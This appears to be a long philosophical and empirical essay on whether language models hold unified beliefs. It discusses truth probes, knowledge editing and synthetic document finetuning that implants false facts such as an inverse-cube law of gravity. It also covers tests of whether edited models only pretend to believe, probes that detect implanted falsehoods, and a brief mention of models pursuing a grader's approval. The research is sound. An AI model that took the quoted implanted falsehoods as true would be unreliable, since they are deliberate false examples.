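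Even this probe reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed a script in which the model enthuses about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but flipped for questions about chakras. The model's answers changed similarly, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The replayed text was not evidence that chakras have powers, so it gave a model with a unified belief state no reason to revise its beliefs.

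In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung with the side that was speaking. A believer might change its mind after a good argument, but it would not change back at every turn. Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as a sign that the model was playing roles. Stories presented as fiction changed the readings much less. If the probe reads a role's commitments, a steadier belief could exist elsewhere in the activations, or each role could be a separate believer with steady beliefs of its own. The researchers read the activations after the answer was already in the text, and they say they therefore could not directly check whether what the probe reads affects behaviour.

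Such a test would be hard to run on the citing assistant. Researchers apply a probe to a statement, and a conversation about tax contains no statement about the software. They would have to add "the software shows citations", which would make the conversation about the software. The probe's reading might then be 0.02 even if the assistant's credence in that statement had been 0.9 just before, while it was citing.

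*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of changing which statements count as true, called P-StaT ("perturbation stability of truth"). The researchers used 16 open models and added fictional statements ("Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and invented statements ("Norminsk is located in Jamoates") to the usual true and false ones.

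In one test, they retrained a probe with the invented statements labelled as true, and counted the true statements that the new probe no longer marked as true. In the other, they put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked the model to classify true statements as true, false or neither. The last column below gives the number of true statements that the model stopped calling true in the second test, as a share of those it called true without the invented statements.

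| Subject | Truths lost after retraining the probe | Truths lost after the prompt | Share of accepted truths lost after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1% | 36.3% | 59% |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5% | 27.1% | 66% |
| Meanings of words | 32.7% | 21.4% | 53% |

The first test measures how clearly the activations separate real truths from invented statements. It doesn't change the model, so it can't have flipped any of the model's beliefs. The activations separate the two well for cities and poorly for the meanings of words, where much of what counts as "true" depends on how the researchers label the examples. Fictional statements caused fewer losses in every case, at most 4.1% with probes.

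The prompt test is closer to a test of unity, because a list of invented towns is no evidence about where Surat is. The losses are large, but the models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters and had to answer with a single letter. Even without the invented towns in the prompt, they accepted only 61% of the true statements about cities, so difficulty with the format probably explains some of the instability.

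### One fact in several places

A probe reads a statement after all of it has appeared, so it can't show where the model found the information. Training may have stored the same fact more than once. Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". When it predicts the title, it has already seen the name, so training strengthens the link from name to title. Training doesn't strengthen the reverse link, because the title hasn't appeared when the model predicts the name. The lookup tables that editing methods alter may therefore map Barrington to the film without mapping the film to Barrington.

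This produces the reversal failure, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't supply A when given B. A valid test needs a reversed question whose answer follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B may not provide one, since "Anna is a doctor" doesn't make Anna the answer to "Who is a doctor?" *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to word order rather than to a misunderstanding of how relations reverse, and reports that training on both orders largely removes it.

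Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models after such a repair. They trained the models on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction only. Models that learned by predicting the next token answered almost none of the reversed questions about the one-direction facts. When training sometimes hid the name and made the model recover it from the rest of the sentence, Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities, and an older kind of model answered 86.4%. Both scored zero when training never hid the name.

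Even the repaired models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. In Gemma, the activations for the two were far apart. Given the difference between two facts' activations, a simple classifier could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. A more complicated link might still exist. The experiments used small models and invented facts, whereas ordinary training text often states well-known facts in both orders.

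Such a model resembles Elga and Rayo's Jack, who can recall a neighbour's apartment number when given the name, but not the name when given the number. The model doesn't believe that someone else directed the film, and it might agree that Barrington did if someone suggested her. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the model's credences differ between contexts, but stronger evidence that they lack a common cause. Credences stored as separate entries can agree until an edit changes only one of them.

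Models show a similar limit on two-step questions. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models that could name a person's closest friend and, separately, give that friend's birth date. The models were 97% accurate on these single facts but still failed when asked directly for the birth date of the person's closest friend. Training on combined questions helped them answer new ones about the people who appeared in that training, but never about anyone else.

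One explanation is that a model's layers run in a fixed order. If layer 10 links the friend to a birth date, but the model identifies the friend only at layer 15, it can't go back to layer 10 and would need a second copy of the date in a later layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that fit this explanation, in which models often retrieve the middle person correctly but higher layers don't use the result.

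The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested models that run the same layers twice. These models also answered almost no two-step questions when the two-step training examples omitted the middle name. Two redesigned versions, which passed the middle name to the second run as an ordinary input token, answered nearly all of these questions after training on the answers alone. When they trained the redesigned models to predict every token, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined, although the models could still recall both facts.

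Much larger current models have the same difficulty. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. From memory, the models correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps, although they could recall every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps.

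These are failures to draw a conclusion, and a system with the same credences in every context could also have them. But they do show that a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it partway through a calculation. Written reasoning can get around this, because once the model writes down the middle step, it can use that text in later steps.

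## How far implanted facts spread through a model

If a model keeps several copies of a fact, or can't retrieve it partway through a calculation, an edit may change some of its answers but not others. Researchers can test this by editing a belief and measuring how fully the model treats the new claim as true (its "uptake") in many kinds of context.

Researchers first have to decide how far an implanted fact should spread, which is often unclear. Someone who learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian or both are something else, but no accepted rule gives the probability of each. In 2024 Hase and colleagues avoided this difficulty by building an artificial world simple enough to calculate the right answers.

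### A new university and the same old job

Researchers generated 1.26 million short documents about people and other entities in Wikidata, a public database, using sentences such as "Grace Stone Coates educated at scions". Some properties affected others, so that where a person had studied, for example, made some occupations more likely. The researchers trained a small model with 83 million weights on these documents alone, until it could correctly complete more than 90% of 100,000 facts.

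For comparison, they wrote a program that counted the same sentences and applied Bayes' theorem. It gives the probability that a person has job *j* as

P(j) = Σᵤ P(j | u) × P(u),

where P(u) is the probability that the person studied at university *u*, and P(j | u) is roughly the share of that university's graduates who have the job.

In one test, an edit made the model place Coates at San Salvador University. Given the same news, the program raised its probability for that university to 0.95, and "politician" replaced "Hollywood producer" as her most likely occupation, with a probability of 0.27. (If 28% of San Salvador's graduates were politicians, and 8% of graduates from the other universities she might have attended, the probability that she was a politician would be 0.95 × 0.28 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.27.) The edited model gave the new university but didn't change its answer about her occupation.

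The 5,000 test edits followed the same pattern. When an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same subject, the model always completed the edited sentence correctly, but its accuracy on the second fact fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after. Facts about other subjects hardly changed.

The 1% figure shows that the edits didn't spread, but it is weaker evidence that the model was irrational. The documents also stated Coates's occupation directly. The program uses such sentences only to estimate how common each occupation is among a university's graduates, so changing her university changes her likely occupation. A person who had often read that Coates was a producer could reasonably go on believing it after learning that she had studied somewhere else. The program's answers are correct for this artificial world, where the university sets the chances of each occupation, but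 the model would have had to infer that rule from the text.

The edit also failed to carry over to the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. This inference is simpler, but the model had apparently never learned what "true", "not" and "and" meant, and its probabilities broke the rules of logic even before the edits. Because Hase and colleagues used a small model trained only to predict text, the experiment can't show whether the failures came from the editing method, the model's inconsistency or its imitation of its training text.

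They doubt that language models have learned any procedure for revising beliefs. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, and later training uses a fixed set of human judgements, so neither rewards a model for updating correctly on new information. An edit that makes "San Salvador University" a more probable continuation trains the model further to predict text, which may have little to do with revising a belief. But they also cite a finding that, during fine-tuning, models sometimes rely more on sources that have proved informative.

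### Belief depth in a larger model

Implanted facts spread much further in larger models trained on more text. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pre-training. It has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it), robustness (whether the model keeps it under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the model's activations resemble those for true statements).

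One study implanted 24 false facts, with four levels of plausibility, in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, it compared a persuasive system prompt, direct changes to the weights using AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents.

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Contradicts specialist knowledge | 5 | Traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios |
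| Concerns an event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Concerns an event after the training data ended | 5 | The US never implemented the tariffs it announced in April 2025 |

To test whether implanted facts generalized, the researchers asked the models to do practical tasks, answer questions about consequences, and make rough numerical estimates. One implanted fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

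Prompting and document training both spread most facts to all three kinds of task, though facts that contradicted basic knowledge spread less well to practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to spread facts this way. For example, the prompted and document-trained models built the supposed Fibonacci discovery into a trading program they had to repair, and mentioned it when estimating the tuition income of finance and psychology courses. The AlphaEdit model used it in neither task. Results for the most recent events are weaker evidence about editing, because the real events were surprising and so the unedited model often favoured the false versions already.

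In the robustness tests, document-trained models usually kept all but the least plausible implanted facts, while prompted models often gave them up. The researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find errors in text that stated the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. When each model was told it had been trained on something false, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, but the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

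The prompted model's reversal is compatible with a unified belief state, because the warning gave the model a reason to discount the system prompt. The reversal does show that the model still had access to the information about the real vote.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the document-trained models were only pretending to believe the implanted facts. For comparison, they told an unedited model to pretend that a false claim was true. When a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned false claims about specialist subjects and past events much more often than the document-trained models did. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3 32B, reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens, switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases. Current models reason for far longer, and developers may have trained some of them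 to question their own assumptions.

When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the document-trained models' uptake of the implanted facts fell substantially. But an unedited model moved about as far towards most false facts when the search result supported them, so the drop doesn't show that an implanted belief is shallower than a genuine one.

### The gravity case

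Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravitational pull between them to a quarter under Newton's law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law. After training on documents that stated the inverse-cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems. The implanted law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model identified the law as false.

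This resembles the citing assistant, with one credence for solving problems and another for criticising texts. But the request to criticise changed more than the framing. In the version of this test that Slocum and colleagues print in full, the user says that another model with some false beliefs wrote the text, which is evidence that the text contains an error.

Suppose the text makes five independent claims, and the model has a credence of 0.9 in the inverse-cube law and 0.99 in each of the other four. The probability that all five are true is 0.9 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.865, so the probability of at least one error is 0.135. Once the model learns that there is an error, the probability that the law is false rises from 0.1 to

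0.1 / 0.135 ≈ 0.74.

Someone who had a single credence in the law and doubted it slightly would therefore use it in calculations and also identify it as the most likely mistake.

Researchers could test this explanation by giving the model the same warning about a text that states Newton's law correctly. A model that believed the inverse-cube law in every context should identify the inverse-square law as an error. Researchers could also ask the model to comment on the original text without implying that anything is wrong with it.

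For some facts, models were better at finding the falsehood when researchers attributed the text to another model rather than to the model itself. This suggests a framing effect, since the author's identity is at most weak evidence about whether the fact is true. In another test, the model read full descriptions of the true and false versions of the world and had to say which was more likely. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge did badly here too, even after document training. A model may apply the inverse-cube law when a problem calls for a formula, but recall Newton's law when it has to compare the two.

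### What probes find after an edit

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of truth probe. They trained the standard probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted facts, such as a claim that a named airline belonged to the category "company". They applied it to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact, once with the implanted answer and once with the correct answer. An edit succeeded on this test if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false.

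Document training and prompting both did well on the probe test, except with the most implausible facts. Prompting's success makes the result harder to interpret, because prompted models often dropped the same facts when told to scrutinise them. The probe may have tracked what was true according to the current text, as probes did in the "opposite day" conversations. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's support for the implanted facts fell more in the prompted model than in the document-trained one.

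An implanted fact can look more like a truth than a falsehood and still differ from both. The adversarial probe tests for this difference. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and chose 20 other facts that they did not implant. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics to classify statements as true or false, with the implanted falsehoods labeled false, then tested it on the remaining topic. Implanting true facts as well made it harder for the probe to succeed only by detecting recent training on synthetic text.

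The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. For these facts, the researchers found no single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge across topics.

Where the probe succeeded, it may have detected that the implanted facts were surprising, rather than that the model disbelieved them. The researchers analysed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. The probe relied partly on features for false statements and hypothetical scenarios, and partly on features for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. A person can believe a fact and remember that it was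 surprising, and a model might do the same. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the edited models often named the implanted fact.

Neither probe directly tests for a unified belief state, because both read only answers to questions about the implanted fact.

### A fact slot in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger came closer to teaching a model a general way to take on new facts. They trained it to accept whatever is in a labelled slot in the prompt, and they counted an answer as showing belief if it treated a new fact in the slot as true without mentioning the slot or the prompt.

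On simple questions about new facts, the original Qwen3 8B met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. The trained model also used most kinds of new fact when making estimates and answering questions about consequences, nearly as often as models trained on documents about a single fact. On practical tasks, its answers were much more likely to mention that the fact came from the prompt.

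The trained model's answers were less stable under push-back. In this test, the user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references state the opposite. Across 80 facts, the trained model still asserted the fact after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single fact kept asserting it more often. A model that gives way may still have a unified belief state, since the user's claim about authoritative references is evidence, and even unedited models can abandon the claim that the Earth is round under pressure.

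Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to reduce mentions of the prompt, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without ever naming the slot, even in its written reasoning. Survival under push-back rose to 55%. But the reward closely matched their measure of belief, and they warn that the training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the slot without strengthening its belief in the fact.

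They therefore examined the activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer's activations are steering the model towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, the average count was 0.53 just after a false fact in the slot and 0.007 just after a true one. In the model trained with the slot, the average was 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one, even before reinforcement learning, so this model no longer seemed to flag the false facts.

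Another possible, less favourable explanation for this result is that the model became less likely to flag any falsehood in a system prompt, whether or not it believed the statement. Training also reduced the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Before reinforcement learning, the lens also did not predict which facts the model would defend when challenged.

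Sutradhar and Roger have other doubts about their measure. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 76% for the new facts but about 60% for facts from two public datasets. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on the new facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the slot. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that a model believes facts about its own situation, such as that software removes the assistant's citations, because the model might simply be going along with what it was told.

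### Changes that spread too far

A good revision also leaves unrelated beliefs alone. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented things such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model assigned the invented things an average 0.8% probability of being real. In models trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 34%, although those documents gave no evidence that orrenite exists. The model trained with the slot averaged 12%. All the models remained confident that real things were real.

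Direct changes to the weights can do broader damage. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested such methods while varying the number of edits and the complexity of the knowledge, and found that they consistently harmed the models' core abilities. A simple method that retrieves the new information when the model needs it did better in every condition. The paper proposes that a local change spreads along fragile directions in the activations and disrupts unrelated processing. When a model edited in this way fails to act on a new claim, the old belief may have survived, or the damaged model may no longer be able to infer what follows from the claim.

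Researchers can avoid both kinds of damage by presenting new information in the prompt. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, does this in 2,400 synthetic reasoning problems and compares the models' conclusions with the AGM postulates. All seven models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency). But they often changed more than the new information required, which violates Inclusion, and they gave up unrelated beliefs, which the benchmark counts as a violation of Preservation. *AGM-Bench* and *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) both use Vacuity for the narrower rule that new information compatible with the old beliefs should not displace any of them.

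Models did worse with repeated revisions. They kept using retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over several. Both date from early 2025, so current models may do better. The test problems are also synthetic, and a model that reasons badly about premises in a prompt could still have a single credence in each ordinary fact.

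The original AGM theory also has a gap when beliefs are revised repeatedly, because it makes the result of each revision depend only on the current set of beliefs and the new sentence. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) explains that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl replaced the set with a belief state, which determines a set of beliefs but can contain more. For example, two assistants might both believe that the software removes citations, but only one would give up the belief after a user complained about a dead link. An edited model could likewise answer every current question the same way as a model that learned the claim normally, but respond differently to new evidence.

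### What deep uptake would show

If researchers implanted a claim and found high uptake in every context they tried, the documents could have revised either a single belief or many separate fragments of belief. Each fragment would guide the model in some contexts and would have changed because of documents resembling those contexts. Forty thousand varied documents could change many fragments at once.

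An experiment with less varied documents gives some support to the second explanation. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the same universe description. Greater variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the fact, but greatly increased its use of the fact in tasks that depended on it indirectly. If the paraphrases had revised one belief that guided the model in every context, its responses on the indirect tasks should have changed along with its direct answers.

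A defender of a unified belief state could reply that direct questions are easy, so a weak belief and a strong one may both score near the maximum. Harder tasks would then reveal a difference in strength, not a second belief. The defender might also say that the model had the belief but couldn't retrieve it without a cue. But that would concede the point at issue, because a belief that the model can't retrieve during a task doesn't guide what it does there.

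Other results suggest that many contexts share some information. The documents were in English, but uptake was just as high when the researchers asked their questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. The documents were written like pre-training text, yet the facts spread to tasks with software tools. A rank-one change to the weights, which alters a matrix along a single direction, was enough to produce strong uptake after ten passes through the documents. The rank-one changes that Hase and colleagues made to a much smaller model didn't spread, so the simplicity of a change doesn't by itself keep it local.

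Deep uptake of an implanted fact is also poor evidence that a model revised its beliefs in response to reasons. Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document as synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. The model could identify the documents as false when asked, but the labels hardly reduced uptake except for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. An agent that updated on evidence would not come to believe a claim because of documents labelled as false. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference to uptake.

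Training the model to pretend did block uptake of the facts. The researchers trained it on conversations with a system prompt stating that the facts were false and instructing the model to act as if they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays roles but not how it ordinarily answers. A model with fragmented beliefs could behave this way, but so could a model with unified beliefs that had learned only how to follow such an instruction.

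Deep uptake of an implanted fact doesn't guarantee consistency. Sutradhar and Roger report that document training substantially increased belief depth, but most of their single-fact models still couldn't support a consistent account of a world in which the fact was true. Such a model might give the implanted answer in every context and still give contradictory answers about what follows from it.

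Training might make contexts with separate beliefs agree, just as someone could add the same sentence to two copies of a file. To find out whether the agreement has a shared cause, researchers would need a second, deliberately narrow edit. They could first train the citing assistant on varied documents until it treated the removal of citations as a fact, both in conversations about the software and in tax advice. They could then train it on a few direct questions to say that users can see citations again, and check its tax advice. If the assistant cites only for its users' benefit and one stored belief guides both contexts, the citations should return. If the documents taught each context a separate belief, the assistant would say that users can see citations but still leave them out of its tax advice.

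## Whether "the belief was not updated" has a definite truth value

Suppose researchers train the citing assistant on documents saying that the software removes citations, then measure how often it treats this claim as true in its replies in three kinds of context. The rate is 95% when they quiz it about the software, 80% when a user asks it to explain how the service displays answers, and 30% when it writes ordinary answers. A list of rates like this is an uptake profile.

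The 30% figure can't come from counting citations, because the assistant may include them whether or not it takes the links to be visible. The researchers could instead check whether each answer would make sense to someone who can't see the links. For example, an assistant that takes the links to be visible might write that the filing deadline is on the page linked below, while one that takes them to be hidden would write out the date.

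Real edits give similar results. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post from Apollo Research, describes a "saliency problem" in which edited models recall an implanted fact when asked about it, but the fact doesn't affect their reasoning or actions in later tasks. Højmark and colleagues had the same trouble in early experiments. Recall stayed low in some test environments even after they changed the training to make the facts more prominent.

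Did the edit update the citing assistant's belief? There is an argument that the question has no definite answer:

1. "The belief was not updated" presupposes that one state was the model's belief.
2. Where b_c(p) differs between contexts that differ only in framing, no context has a better claim than the others to show the model's belief.
3. Without a privileged context, the sentence is neither true nor false until someone names a context.

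If all three premises hold, many reports of failed updates are ill-posed, because their truth depends on something they leave out.

### Whether the sentence refers to a single state

"The belief was not updated" seems to presuppose that the model has one belief on the matter, and a model whose credence varies with framing doesn't satisfy that presupposition. "Ann's car is still broken" similarly presupposes that Ann has one car. If she has three and one of them runs, her mechanic can't call the sentence true or false without asking which car it refers to.

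But "the belief was not updated" could also be a general claim about every context, just as "the lights are off" is about every light in the house and doesn't presuppose a single light. "The lights are off" is true if every light is off and false if every light is on. If only the kitchen light is on, people hesitate to call the sentence true or false, and mention the kitchen instead.

Let u(c) be the uptake in a kind of context c, and let t be the threshold uptake researchers require to call a belief updated. On the general reading, "the belief was updated" is definitely true if u(c) ≥ t for every c, definitely false if u(c) < t for every c, and indefinite otherwise. For the citing assistant, the statement is indefinite for any t above 30% and up to 95%. Any threshold researchers would plausibly choose lies in that range, so agreeing on a precise one wouldn't make the statement definitely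 true or false.

This reading limits the argument to mixed profiles. If document training implants a plausible fact and the model uses it in nearly every test, "the belief was updated" is true, even if the model stores the fact in several places. "The belief was not updated" is likewise true if an edit changes nothing. The difficult cases are claims that a task doesn't prompt the model to recall, and implausible claims such as the inverse-cube law of gravity.

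Almost any belief would also have a mixed profile if researchers kept adding contexts, such as twenty turns of hostile argument. The wording of a test can matter too. When Slocum and colleagues replaced technical language in the training documents with plain language, uptake fell in a test that presented the model with highly technical descriptions. Researchers therefore have to fix the list of contexts before they measure anything, and explain why they included each one.

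### Candidates for a privileged context

Some published standards favour one context over another, but they disagree about the citing assistant. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model that believes something will consistently say so when directly asked. The assistant passes at 95%, though the paper warns that consistency in answering questions may not extend to other contexts. The assistant also passes Geng and colleagues' test, which counts a change in either stated belief or behaviour as a shift in belief. It mostly fails Højmark and colleagues' requirement that a model act on the new claim and not just recall it.

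People attribute beliefs largely to predict what someone will do, which is a reason to give actions more weight than assertions. Smith and colleagues say the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the agent asserts. But a conversational model acts by producing text, so telling a researcher about the interface and telling a user about tax are both utterances. Smith and colleagues see no obvious evidence for deciding which of two contradictory utterances shows the true belief.

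They suggest studying agents that act through software tools, as many current models do. This improves the evidence but doesn't single out one context, because an agent also acts in many contexts. While editing the interface's code, the assistant might delete a "view source" button on the grounds that users never see citations. An hour later, it might email a user a summary that depends on its links. These actions imply different beliefs about the same software.

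Privileging the default persona gives researchers a good reason to ignore what the model says while playing a pirate or a rival company's chatbot. But it leaves the profile at 95%, 80% and 30%, because the same persona answers the quiz, explains the display and writes the tax advice.

Perhaps the model's real belief is the one it expresses after thinking. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses a version of this view for people. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, who defend it, hold that belief governs a person's thoughtful responses and changes with evidence. Gendler calls whatever governs habits and automatic reactions "alief". In these terms, the assistant would believe that users can't see citations, but would still have an alief that they can.

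Schwitzgebel replies that the contrast is overdrawn. Habits respond to evidence too. Someone who starts parking in a new lot may walk towards it after work without thinking. And considered opinions often resist evidence, especially when they are part of someone's politics. Language models raise a further difficulty because their written reasoning becomes part of the context. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it deliberates, so an answer after reflection may express a belief that the reflection produced. The topic of reflection also matters, since the assistant could reason about a tax question for several pages without the software coming up.

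The remaining option is to identify the belief with an internal representation. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) explains Schwitzgebel's distinction between superficial accounts, which identify belief with a pattern of behaviour and other surface phenomena, and deep accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. On a deep account, researchers might set aside all three rates and read the belief from the activations. But the activations also depend on the context, and truth probes can give different readings for the same statement. Also, not every representation is a belief. Schwitzgebel points out that early stages of the visual system contain representations that nobody believes, and that the leading deep accounts also require a representation to be integrated with the rest of the mind. The 30% figure was meant to measure whether the assistant integrates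 "users can't see citations" with its answer-writing.

Smith and colleagues take the more liberal view that a suitable representation might be enough for belief but isn't necessary. They imagine a program that looks up every reply in a huge table. Attributing beliefs to the program might make its behaviour easy to predict, even though a classifier would find no pattern in the stored entries that corresponded to those beliefs.

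These candidates give conflicting results in practice. The activations of Sutradhar and Roger's trained model gave almost no sign that it treated the false facts in its prompt as false, yet it often abandoned them when a user challenged it. For the citing assistant, a probe might classify the new claim as true and the assistant might affirm it after reflection, while most of its answers to users still relied on the old claim.

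Nothing in the model's design settles which of these counts, but a researcher's purpose may. A company that wants its help pages to be accurate cares about the 80%, and one that wants readers to get their deadlines cares about the 30%. The second premise is therefore plausible if it means that no context is privileged for every purpose, but a particular report may still have one that is privileged for its own purpose.

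### Indefinite but not meaningless

A man who is five foot eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, but "tall" still has a meaning and we can still measure his height. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about beliefs with the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes the card is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, but they plainly believe that it isn't at the office.

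A speaker's purpose often makes clear what a sentence leaves out. Schwitzgebel gives the example of his computer, which is stable except after a print job. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it's stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print a dissertation that it isn't. Similarly, if a paper tests an edit only with quiz questions, its report that the belief was not updated means that the model still gave the old answer in the quiz. This is either true or false. The report becomes a problem only when someone uses it to explain behaviour in a context that the paper didn't test.

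Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure how far models pursue a grader's approval. They treat this tendency as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, not as a trait the model has or lacks. Describing a belief as "updated when quizzed" and "not updated when writing answers" likewise limits each claim to a particular kind of input.

Some indefiniteness remains even after we name a kind of context, because 30% is a mixed result. Suppose researchers ask 100 tax questions 20 times each. If 30 questions always produce answers that work without links and 70 never do, then each question has a definite result, and "writing answers" is too broad a category. If every question produces about six such answers in 20, narrowing the context won't help, because the model's behaviour varies even when the text before it is the same.

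Researchers may also be able to measure two credences in the same context. Hase and colleagues note that a model can express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that title a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability near 1 to a statement that it is 80% sure. An edit might change one without the other. To get a definite result, researchers therefore have to specify the measure as well as the context.

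A convention that Schwitzgebel describes for mixed cases would still make every such sentence true or false. It counts "she believes it" as true only when the person clearly believes it, and false otherwise. By this convention, it is false that the assistant believes users can see citations, and also false that it believes they can't. If "updated" means that the model now believes the new claim, then "the belief was not updated" is true. Researchers usually take a failed update to mean that the old belief survives, but under this convention that doesn't follow.

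The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a report that a belief was not updated is ill-posed if the uptake profile is mixed, neither the report nor its purpose specifies a context, and the report's conclusion depends on which context is chosen.

### What four theorists would report

Philosophers who agree on the figures of 95%, 80% and 30% can still disagree about how to interpret them. A realist about one hidden belief thinks the assistant has a definite credence, which the three rates measure imperfectly. On this view, "the belief was not updated" is true or false, even if nobody can tell which. The realist can say either that the assistant believes the new claim but often fails to use it, or that it believes the old claim and has learned to recite the new one.

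The realist can make a prediction with Smolin and Wilder's formula, in which one hidden credence drives every answer but each kind of question has its own threshold. If uptake responds equally sharply to this credence in all three contexts, further training that triples the odds of uptake in one context should triple them in the others. The quiz odds would rise from 19:1 to 57:1, and the three rates would rise to about 98%, 92% and 56%. If the quiz rate rose as predicted but the rate for ordinary answers stayed at 30%, this version of the one-belief account would be wrong. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even some inconsistent models may draw on one shared quantity, which is expressed on different scales under different framings.

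Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its behaviour well enough. Beckmann and Butlin's criteria are accuracy, predictive power and tractability (the attribution must be simple enough to use). The table below shows how often three attributions would correctly predict the assistant's behaviour, first with equal numbers of each kind of context, then with 90% ordinary answers and 5% of each other kind.

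| Attributed belief | Equal mix | Mostly ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| The new claim in every context | 68% | 36% |
| The old claim in every context | 32% | 64% |
| The new claim in talk about the software, the old one in ordinary answers | 82% | 72% |

If an interpretationist has to attribute one belief across all contexts, the choice depends on how often each context comes up. A divided attribution does better either way and takes only one extra clause to state. The interpretationist would probably accept that small loss of simplicity and say that the assistant believes the new claim when it talks about the software but mostly relies on the old one when it writes answers.

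A defender of fragments would give almost the same report but add a claim about how the division arose. Egan compares a fragmented mind to an atlas, with different maps for different tasks. The edit would have revised the map that guides talk about the software and only occasionally changed the one that guides answers. On this account, a partial update is an ordinary result of learning. Egan's character Lucille can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* is called, but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it is Gretl. A quiz that names the citation software may help the assistant in the same way.

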